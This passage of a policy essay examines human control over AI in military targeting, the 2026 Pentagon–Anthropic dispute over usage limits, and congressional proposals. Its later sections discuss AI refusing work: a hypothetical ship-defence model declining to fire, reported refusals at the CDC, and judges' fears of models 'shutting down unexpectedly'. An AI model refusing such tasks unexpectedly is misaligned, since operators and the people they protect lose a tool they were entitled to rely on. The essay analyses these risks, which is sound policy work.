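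This left engineers without guidance on what to build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, using a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it can respond to reasons and is really their own. Someone under a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its software and the people around it as one such process, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

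The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, it would correctly detect whether there were children at the target, and its behaviour would change if the commander's reasons changed.

The tracking condition rules out systems that give correct answers for irrelevant reasons. One example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Similarly, a weapon that identified launchers by recognising concrete launch pads might pass every test at home and then attack a car park. The condition also rules out a weapon that can tell soldiers from civilians in general but not on a crowded street where some civilians seem to have taken up arms.

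The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. This understanding may come well before the event. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

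Tracing rules out an arrangement that could easily arise. Suppose the drone's programmers know that it confuses crane lorries with launchers, but think that its use is the officers' responsibility. The officers accept that responsibility, but nobody has told them about the lorries. Everybody means well, but the drone is outside meaningful human control because no single person both understands it and feels responsible for its use. Naming an accountable commander does not solve the problem if the commander doesn't know that the drone makes this mistake.

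A general would need to know a lot before sending out an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list of considerations by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, that covers the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its crew are trained.

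Under these conditions, a person in the loop who just presses a button when a light comes on has no meaningful control. But a person doesn't have to approve every shot. The reasons the machine tracks may be those of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator, and the responsible person may be far away. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require more understanding than Article 36 does, but are less strict about timing. They do not think the robots of 2018 could meet the tracking condition on an ordinary battlefield, but they leave open that later ones might.

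Their account leaves others to decide how reliably a system must track reasons and whose reasons count. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is guilty.

### Davidovic's argument about agents

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Jovana Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, shifts the question from the weapon to the earlier steps of the kill chain, the process that runs from finding a target to striking it. Her main concern is data fusion, which combines drone video, radar tracks, intercepted calls and patrol reports into one picture.

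Older fusion software searches for what its programmers specified, while an agent built on a language model can take an order in plain words. In Davidovic's example, a commander says there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent searches all the feeds, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and names a truck.

Her argument against using such agents to choose targets has four premises:

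1. People must keep some judgment in the kill chain, and their judgment counts only if it is a key part of explaining and justifying why a strike happened.
2. The main reasons why forces strike one target and not another are the aim of the mission and the intelligence that picked out the target.
3. When a language-model agent fuses the intelligence, the agent takes over both initiative and interpretation. It decides where to look next and when to consult a person, and it decides what the evidence and its orders mean.
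4. An officer who approves the strike at the end reasons only about the selection that the agent made.

From these she concludes that the officer's approval does not amount to human judgment of the strike in any sense that matters.

An agent interprets the commander's intentions, which makes this worse than ordinary reliance on software. If told to keep control of the air over a sector, it would set its own smaller goals and reorder them when a new radar track appeared. It would also use information from past events, so it might raise its threat estimate for a place that looks quiet to the officer because a pattern in the radar data came before an ambush last week. When the agent treats two situations differently even though they look the same, the officer cannot easily tell whether it had relevant information or made a mistake.

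Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. A policeman tells the prosecutor that someone like the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right kind of gun, but he leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who is innocent. She signed the papers, but she made the error because of what the policeman left out.

### How well the premises hold up

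Davidovic words the premise about explanation in two ways. She describes the minimum as human judgment being a key part of the explanation, but when she answers objections she asks only that it be a part. A colonel who orders strikes on fuel trucks in one valley on one night clearly meets the weaker requirement, since nobody could explain why a truck was burning without mentioning her order. The argument works only with the stronger requirement. Whether we should accept that requirement depends on why we want a person involved, and Davidovic's reasons include safety, responsibility and human dignity. The stronger requirement makes sense for responsibility but less sense for safety, because if the agent picked the wrong truck less often than human analysts do, using it would save lives whether or not human judgment was a key part of the explanation.

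The claim about intelligence is truer of some targets than others. Planners may have chosen a railway bridge months before the war, so fusing the latest drone video with other intelligence adds little to the case for striking it. The case for striking a moving truck, or a man whom analysts know only by his daily routine, rests almost entirely on the fused intelligence.

Evidence that agents already do this work is incomplete. Davidovic uses Anduril's Lattice, which connects sensors and weapons in one display, to show what such an agent might do, but she says there is no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its centre. Dan Summers writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (War on the Rocks, October 2026) that the Maven system ran Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war and helped to generate and rank targets. This does not show that the model decided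 for itself where to search. The Pentagon is moving towards such use, and its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Designers can also limit an agent's initiative. Davidovic herself recommends building parts of the control software that no language model interprets. Designers could use such a part to fix a list of sources that the agent must always check and show, including anything that contradicts its conclusion. This would give people back some of the initiative, but the agent would still do the interpreting, because it would decide what counts as a contradiction.

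The comparison with the prosecutor works only if she could not see the rest of the file. Some reviewers have information beyond what they are shown. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, declined to report a confirmed attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. Although Petrov was at the end of the chain, his judgment was meaningful because he knew something relevant that had not come from the satellites.

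An officer with a ranked list of forty buildings rarely has that kind of knowledge about each one. So the premise is true when the reviewer sees only what the agent supplies, and false when the reviewer has independent knowledge or can open the file and has time to read it. Experiments are needed to show how often reviewers have that time.

Davidovic considers it unrealistic to ban these agents from data fusion and battle management. Instead, she wants governments to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it cannot work, to test agents much more rigorously, and to limit how far removed a person's judgment may be from the result. She calls a nominal sign-off "window-dressing". Anyone who accepts her argument and still holds that a person must judge each use of force has to keep these agents out of target selection, which few governments seem willing to do.

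### Weapons that already fire without approval

Critics of the requirement reply that armed forces stopped approving every shot long ago. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a rotary gun on warships that can shoot at incoming missiles by itself once an operator switches it to that mode. A pilot cannot supervise a radar-hunting missile after firing it. The missile flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker and destroys the radar it finds. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that work under human supervision but need no approval for each shot.

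Horowitz and Scharre also criticized a 2014 definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, that required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". They wrote that no army has had that since the catapult. Scharre had likewise objected in Just Security in 2014 that such standards assume far more control than people have over the homing munitions that every major military uses.

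Their own definition requires less. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to make sure the action is lawful. Designers must test the weapon, and armies must train its users, so that they control it effectively. A fighter pilot who fires at a blip beyond the horizon can meet all these requirements, even though all the pilot's information came from a computer.

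This reply defeats any version of the view that requires a person to fire each shot, but not Article 36's version. In its first paper, Article 36 reported the argument that people can lawfully use weapons such as ship-mounted anti-missile guns because the operator understands what triggers the sensor and controls where and for how long it is on. Summers similarly argues that a fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision a person has already made and an automatic air defence works within narrow limits people set in advance, whereas AI in targeting makes the decision itself.

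Weapons used within narrow limits can still make fatal errors. Horowitz and Scharre cite the early phase of the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot air defences shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. A Patriot battery only has to classify flying objects, whereas an agent that fuses intelligence has to interpret whatever appears in its feeds. The long record of defensive weapons is therefore weak support for trusting such an agent.

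### Judging in advance

Another reply is that people can use their judgment earlier, when they plan an operation or design a machine. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures will send an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that if they send it anywhere else, the blame can be clearly traced to them. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against these weapons, argues instead that a person must decide close to the time of each attack.

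Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require someone to be close in space or time, and that procedures help to settle who is responsible. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because an order to assess a weapon does not give a commander the ability to assess it. People who depend on computers for decisions may also come to feel less responsible for the results.

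Advance judgment becomes less reliable the longer it has to last. If a commander has just watched video of a two-mile beach that is empty except for three launchers, and sends the coastal drone there for half an hour, she can predict fairly well what it will do. If she sends it along two hundred miles of coast for six weeks, fishing crews will move, refugees may camp by the road, and her own aims may change, so her original judgment will be out of date.

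Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step, and notes growing agreement in international talks that judgment before deployment can count as human judgment. But she thinks that judgment made too far ahead of the use of force no longer serves its purpose. This happens sooner with the agents she describes than with a drone, because the agents themselves change as well as their surroundings. A commander may have tested an agent thoroughly on Monday, but by Friday its memory holds four days of observations that the commander has not seen. Wiping the memory on a fixed schedule would help, but the agent would lose much of what makes it useful.

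### Trusting a subordinate

Commanders have always depended on other people's interpretations. A general who reads an intelligence summary has not heard the intercepts, and a staff officer chose what to include. If the general can still exercise human judgment in that case, perhaps the same is true when an AI agent does the interpreting.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues that a machine should inform the decision to kill but never make it. He bases this on his experience leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts showed the enemy closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little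 to confuse them, and objects mainly to their use in close ground combat.

On accuracy, Ramos's story counts against requiring a person to judge each use of force. People judged at every step and still got it wrong, and he thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. The story supports the requirement better on responsibility. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his. He could also have asked his snipers how sure they were, and they would have had to live with the answer.

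*Meaningful Human Command*, which extends the Army's style of command to robots, concedes some of this difference. Military doctrine bases delegation on mutual trust, and trust cannot be mutual with a machine, so the commander can only develop confidence in it. The paper's example is a commander who risks a machine to save a soldier's life, which is an easier case than picking a target. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) criticises the popular comparison of a soldier and an AI system to a centaur, half human and half horse, because AI systems can carry out processes independently. It instead describes people as handlers, who owe the system judgment and care.

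So the comparison with subordinates shows that a commander need not see all the raw evidence, but not that an agent can replace the sniper, because an agent, unlike the sniper, does not share the responsibility.

### What commanders say

Some senior officers share part of this view. In May 2026 Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops must "be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He said he could imagine AI one day determining what to hit, but people would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Melissa Johnson, the command's head of acquisition, said it was using AI to enhance operators' judgment, not replace it.

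Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, made a stronger promise. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said, while praising AI tools that cut hours or days of work to seconds. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

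If Davidovic is right, Cooper could keep the literal terms of his promise even if agents settled most of what mattered before anyone made a final decision, and Deptula's line would be hard to find in practice. Bradley's condition instead concerns whether the machine does what people intend. A force might satisfy it through testing and tight limits, without anyone judging each strike. His view is therefore closer to that of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven than to Article 36's.

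## The view that the supplier may refuse some uses

A few months before Bradley set out his condition, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the Pentagon that its models were not reliable enough to meet it. The company refused to let the department use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's supporters think a company may limit how its products are used, even when the buyer is an army and the use is legal. Pentagon officials reply that a supplier that sets such limits takes over decisions that belong to elected leaders.

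### How the dispute unfolded

The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under looser terms than the public gets. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company for up to $200 million.

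That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, for three months. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that someone might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. He also said he might instead use the Defense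 Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formalized the designation under two statutes. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

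Anthropic sued on March 9 and needed two courts, because Congress sends challenges under one of the statutes straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), issued on April 8, left the other designation in force while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the department obtains AI in wartime to protect one company's finances.

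### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the difference comes from a few words in the two laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system | sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | the same acts, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
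| Ruling | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the government, 2–1 |

Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks, and a company that openly insists on a contract term is not acting covertly. The department argued that Anthropic's public criticism, and a question one of its executives had asked about a military operation, raised a risk that it would commit sabotage. Lin found no basis for that inference. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The statute requires the Secretary to determine that milder measures would not work and to explain this to Congress, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any such measures. A regulation requires a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead.

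Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how its product works by training Claude to decline certain tasks. He had "no reason to doubt" that the company did so "with noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but in his view motive is irrelevant under § 4713. The majority could therefore accept Lin's reading of the statute before her and still rule for the government under § 4713.

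Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that she applied an old rule for reading lists, under which a general phrase at the end takes its meaning from the specific items before it. In her view, "otherwise manipulate" should mean deceptive or subversive manipulation because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce".

Both readings are defensible. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and presumably changed the wording on purpose. But its reading covers many companies. The National Law Review notes that a software firm that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without protection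 is now a supply-chain risk. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary, while Congress's own record describes different threats.

The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the wording of the statutes does not explain, since the same First Amendment applied in both cases. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term. The majority noted that the department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. Lin looked at the same negotiations and concluded that officials were content to make a deal in private while punishing the company in public. Her best evidence is Michael's own risk assessment, which said the danger grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile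 manner through the press". The assessment also gives the contract terms as a reason, so each court could find support in it.

Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors avoid Anthropic altogether, an order the government conceded had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. But by mid-October the department had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

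On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in Law360 that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, supported the request and that the government opposed it on November 18. The full court had not publicly ruled by early December.

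Neither court held that the Pentagon must buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The courts disagree about how heavily the government may penalise a company for refusing. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have tested whether a company may refuse at all, but he did not carry out the threat.

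### The supplier's case

A company that trains a model has seen it fail in ways a buyer has not. In January Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that he was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations. He thought Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In a statement quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

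The reliability argument is a very good reason for a company to tell the Pentagon everything it knows about how its model fails, but a weaker reason for a ban. The department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before they approve it, and a weapon that used Claude to choose targets would normally need senior review under Directive 3000.09. Anthropic's records of Claude's failures would give those reviewers the information they need. The argument also weakens as models improve.

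The objection to surveillance would remain even as models improved, because a model that sifted through Americans' data without mistakes would be more alarming than one that made them. Anthropic based this objection on a judgment about values and about gaps in the law. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

Supporters also appeal to freedom of contract. Companies routinely turn down customers and attach conditions to sales, and the customer can go elsewhere. Henderson thought the majority had damaged that freedom. She wrote that a contractor must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

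But refusing to sell is different from selling and keeping a say in how the product is used. Joel Thayer, whose think tank filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington, says in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael testified in writing that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, that offer was a bad idea, because an officer with missiles on the way cannot wait for someone in San Francisco to answer the phone. A fixed ban would be better, since a commander could plan around it.

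The strongest argument for this view seems to be that there are few other limits on the Pentagon. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons and that the department regularly buys huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service's April report, though some members have since proposed limits. GAO's audit showed that the Pentagon's oversight of itself is also patchy.

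The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the forbidden uses. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a clause ruling them out would not seem to prevent the department from doing anything it wants to do.

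The restriction has a drawback, because somebody has to interpret the clause. Suppose a commander wants to send the coastal drone, now running on Claude, to watch an empty beach for half an hour and destroy any launcher it finds. She has judged the beach herself, so she may not consider this lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic might. Under the company's terms, it could claim a breach of contract, whereas under an "any lawful use" clause the department's own lawyers would settle the matter. This may be why both sides fought so hard over two uses that neither claimed to want.

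Company policy is still a poor substitute for law. Anthropic's limits bind only Anthropic, and its managers can change them without consulting the people who might be watched or bombed.

### The state's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". They disagree about whether a company that withholds a tool is making a military decision.

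How much a supplier's refusal limits the armed forces depends on how many other tools there are. If only one company could build a good enough model, its unelected board could determine what the armed forces could do by refusing. But Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from". With that many, a refusal delays the Pentagon and costs it money but does not stop an operation.

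The time it takes to remove a model can matter. Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove it. For part of that period, American forces were at war with Iran and using a model whose maker the department's Secretary had called a security risk.

The majority in Washington worried most about a failure in the middle of a fight. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). One can imagine a language model that runs a ship's defence system refusing to fire on incoming missiles because its training forbids firing without approval, with the crew learning of the refusal only when the missiles arrive.

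The evidence that Claude would behave like this is thin. The D.C. Circuit relied on past refusals and on a dispute over a military operation. Lin's order describes only one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That public-health agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the court record, the military operation was the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's part in it. The record in California did not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

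The government also changed its account of the danger. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. Anthropic had presented uncontradicted evidence that once a Claude model is on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users type. Nor can it patch the model. It has to train a new one, which the department then tests.

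A new version could still contain a refusal that nobody notices, because testers can try only the situations they think of, and a war will produce others. But every supplier's model carries this risk, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI. Signing an "any lawful use" clause would not remove this risk, because a company can sign one and still sell a model that refuses something its trainers never considered.

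NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, requires that no company be able to disable an AI system while the government is using it. Few people would want a company to have a remote switch, because it might use the switch under political pressure, or by accident after a billing error. According to Lin's findings, Claude Gov already met this requirement. The rule probably matters more for models that a supplier runs on its own computers, because the supplier could disable them by suspending an account. The memorandum also threatens to end the contracts of suppliers that repeatedly break the rule. But a ban on remote switches does not by itself remove refusals that a company has already trained into a model.

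### What other companies accepted

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to Warren's letter, the department has told Congress and the public only that the contracts allow "lawful operational use". She asked for the full texts by July 20, and also asked whether all eight had signed the same language and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower wording that it had not offered Anthropic.

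Outsiders cannot yet tell how much these companies' terms differ from the ones Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced its agreement on February 28, the day after Trump's ban. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His description is fair if the layer blocks nothing, but if it does block some military uses, then the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something like the restrictions it held against Anthropic.

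Some employees of OpenAI and Google took Anthropic's side anyway, and filed a brief for it in Washington in their personal capacities.

The eight agreements weaken both the Pentagon's complaint about a veto and the moral case for refusing. When a rival will sell what one company won't, refusing keeps that company from contributing to a weapon but doesn't stop the weapon from being built. Refusing may still do some good by making the issue public, since few people had heard of "any lawful use" clauses before Anthropic turned one down. Warren suspects that the department is using the other deals to pressure Anthropic to give way.

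### Keeping models replaceable

A different response is to make sure that no single supplier's refusal matters much. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that a state should keep control of everything around the model, which they call decision sovereignty. The state should decide which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, when to change versions, what the limits are, what the system records and who gives final approval. A supplier can erode this control without bad intent, for example by training the model to refuse some requests, updating it, or letting staff grow used to what it won't do.

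In their design, commercial models are interchangeable parts of state-owned software. When an alert comes in at the supply depot, for example, the Army's software notes its source and sends it to one company's model, which returns an analysis in a standard format. The software checks the analysis against the colonel's rules and sends a person anything the rules don't allow. It logs the model, its version and the person's decision. If that model declines the task, or its maker has withdrawn it, the software sends the alert to another company's model, and the colonel's rules and the records stay where they are.

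Wei and Shu propose testing any military AI system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The Pentagon did poorly on that test in March, when it allowed itself six months to replace Claude. If it had been able to switch in a week, Anthropic could have refused without leaving anyone stranded, and Hegseth would have had much less reason to treat the refusal as a threat. The department says its May agreements will prevent "vendor lock", which is the same aim.

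Wei and Shu's design is a concept, and they report no trial of it. Models are also less interchangeable than batteries, because each one fails in its own way. If the colonel has learned that the first model mistakes a routine update for an intrusion, she still doesn't know what mistakes the second will make, and in the middle of an attack she would be relying on the model she knows least. The Army could keep several models tested and ready, but this would cost more. In an autonomous weapon, each swap might also need new approval under Directive 3000.09.

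The government's software cannot remove a refusal that was trained into a model. It can add limits or send the task elsewhere. If every model good enough for a job refuses it, the government has to persuade a company to train one that won't, or train its own.

The design also suits models that give advice better than it suits agents that act. Wei and Shu want models to return structured outputs, "not executable commands", and the state's software to check them before anyone acts on them. Davidovic's objection that an agent has shaped the answer long before anyone checks it also applies here, even though the state owns the software around the agent.

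If models were replaceable, the limits on their use would be set by whoever writes the rules in the state's own software, instead of by the supplier. If the colonel or the department writes those rules, the people who want to use the agent also decide what it may not do. A company that objects cannot stop the state from replacing its model with another.

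## The view that lawmakers and treaties should set the limits

Advocates of legislation and treaties want the outer limits on an AI agent to be set before an operation begins, by a body that will not run the operation. In the United States that body would be Congress, which has the constitutional power to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Between countries, a treaty would set the limits.

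### Why set limits early and from outside

The first argument is that whoever uses a system is a poor judge of how far to restrain it. When the colonel at the supply depot decides whether her agent may cut off a server, she would feel the effects of too much restraint at once, while the harm from too little would come later and fall mostly on other people. Even if she is careful and honest, this can bias her toward letting the agent act. Her superiors have the same bias, as Hegseth showed when his counter-drone memo required officials to explain a refusal but not an approval.

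Lawmakers have their own preferences, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, according to Arms Control Today. But senators vote on limits when they are not responding to a network intrusion, and they must defend their votes in public.

The second argument is that opponents can push each other into giving up human approval. Suppose two navies face each other across a strait, and both have guns that can fire on approaching boats faster than a person could approve. Both admirals would rather have a person approve each shot, because one mistaken salvo could start a war. But if one navy drops the approval, its guns will fire first, so each has a reason to drop it before the other does. One admiral's restraint doesn't remove this pressure. An agreement that both believed in would let both keep the approval without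 losing speed relative to each other. The Pentagon's planners cite the same pressure in their unpublished targeting doctrine.

### What Congress requires now

Congress does most of its rule-making for the armed forces in one yearly law, the National Defense Authorization Act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes how Congress has used recent versions to monitor the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The 2024 act requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. The 2026 act also requires the department to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver, stating the reason for the waiver, the weapon and the expected duration.

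These duties fill some gaps that the directive leaves. If the department finished its overdue update in September and kept the text secret, the committees should know by now. They should also know of any urgent waiver, but the department doesn't have to tell them when a waiver outlasts its expected end. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to fix this gap.

All three laws give Congress information and leave the limits to the Pentagon. The bills for 2027 would go further.

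### The House proposal on planning and targeting

Directive 3000.09 does not cover an agent that narrows several thousand buildings to a list of forty for an officer to approve. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee text from May, would give the department a year to revise the directive and related policies so that they also govern AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The text lists planning, target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering (choosing the munition for a target).

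Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said the department had used many such tools to plan strikes in the Iran war. He pointed out that people with different expertise check one another on a conventional planning staff, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system weighed the same factors.

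The department would have to sort its systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of their use, and set requirements for approval, oversight and authorised use for each category. Its rules would also have to cover how operators intervene and override, what records are needed to trace a decision, how much testing and training each level of risk requires, and when to review an approved system again. A later version adds procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The department would tell Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

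The list is long, but it sets no minimum standards. Congress would order the Pentagon to write limits but let it decide what they are. The approval rules need only be "appropriate and operationally responsive", so the department could put target-ranking agents in a category that needs only a local commander's signature and still comply. The policy would probably not cover the depot's agent, since cutting a laptop off a network is hardly a use of force.

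Another section of the same subcommittee text, however, is aimed at faster adoption. It would have the department build a process for putting new AI models on its internal platforms within 30 days of their public release. Developers release new models many times a year, so the model inside a planning agent could change several times before the rules for that agent were due.

### The Senate proposal

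The Senate Armed Services Committee, which finished its draft on June 10, wrote more of the requirements itself. The draft keeps Directive 3000.09's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require that a person be able to supervise systems, intervene or stop them, and fall back to manual control. Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The directive's senior review would become law, so no Secretary could abolish it by memo. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work "against adaptive adversaries", but the department's budget request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

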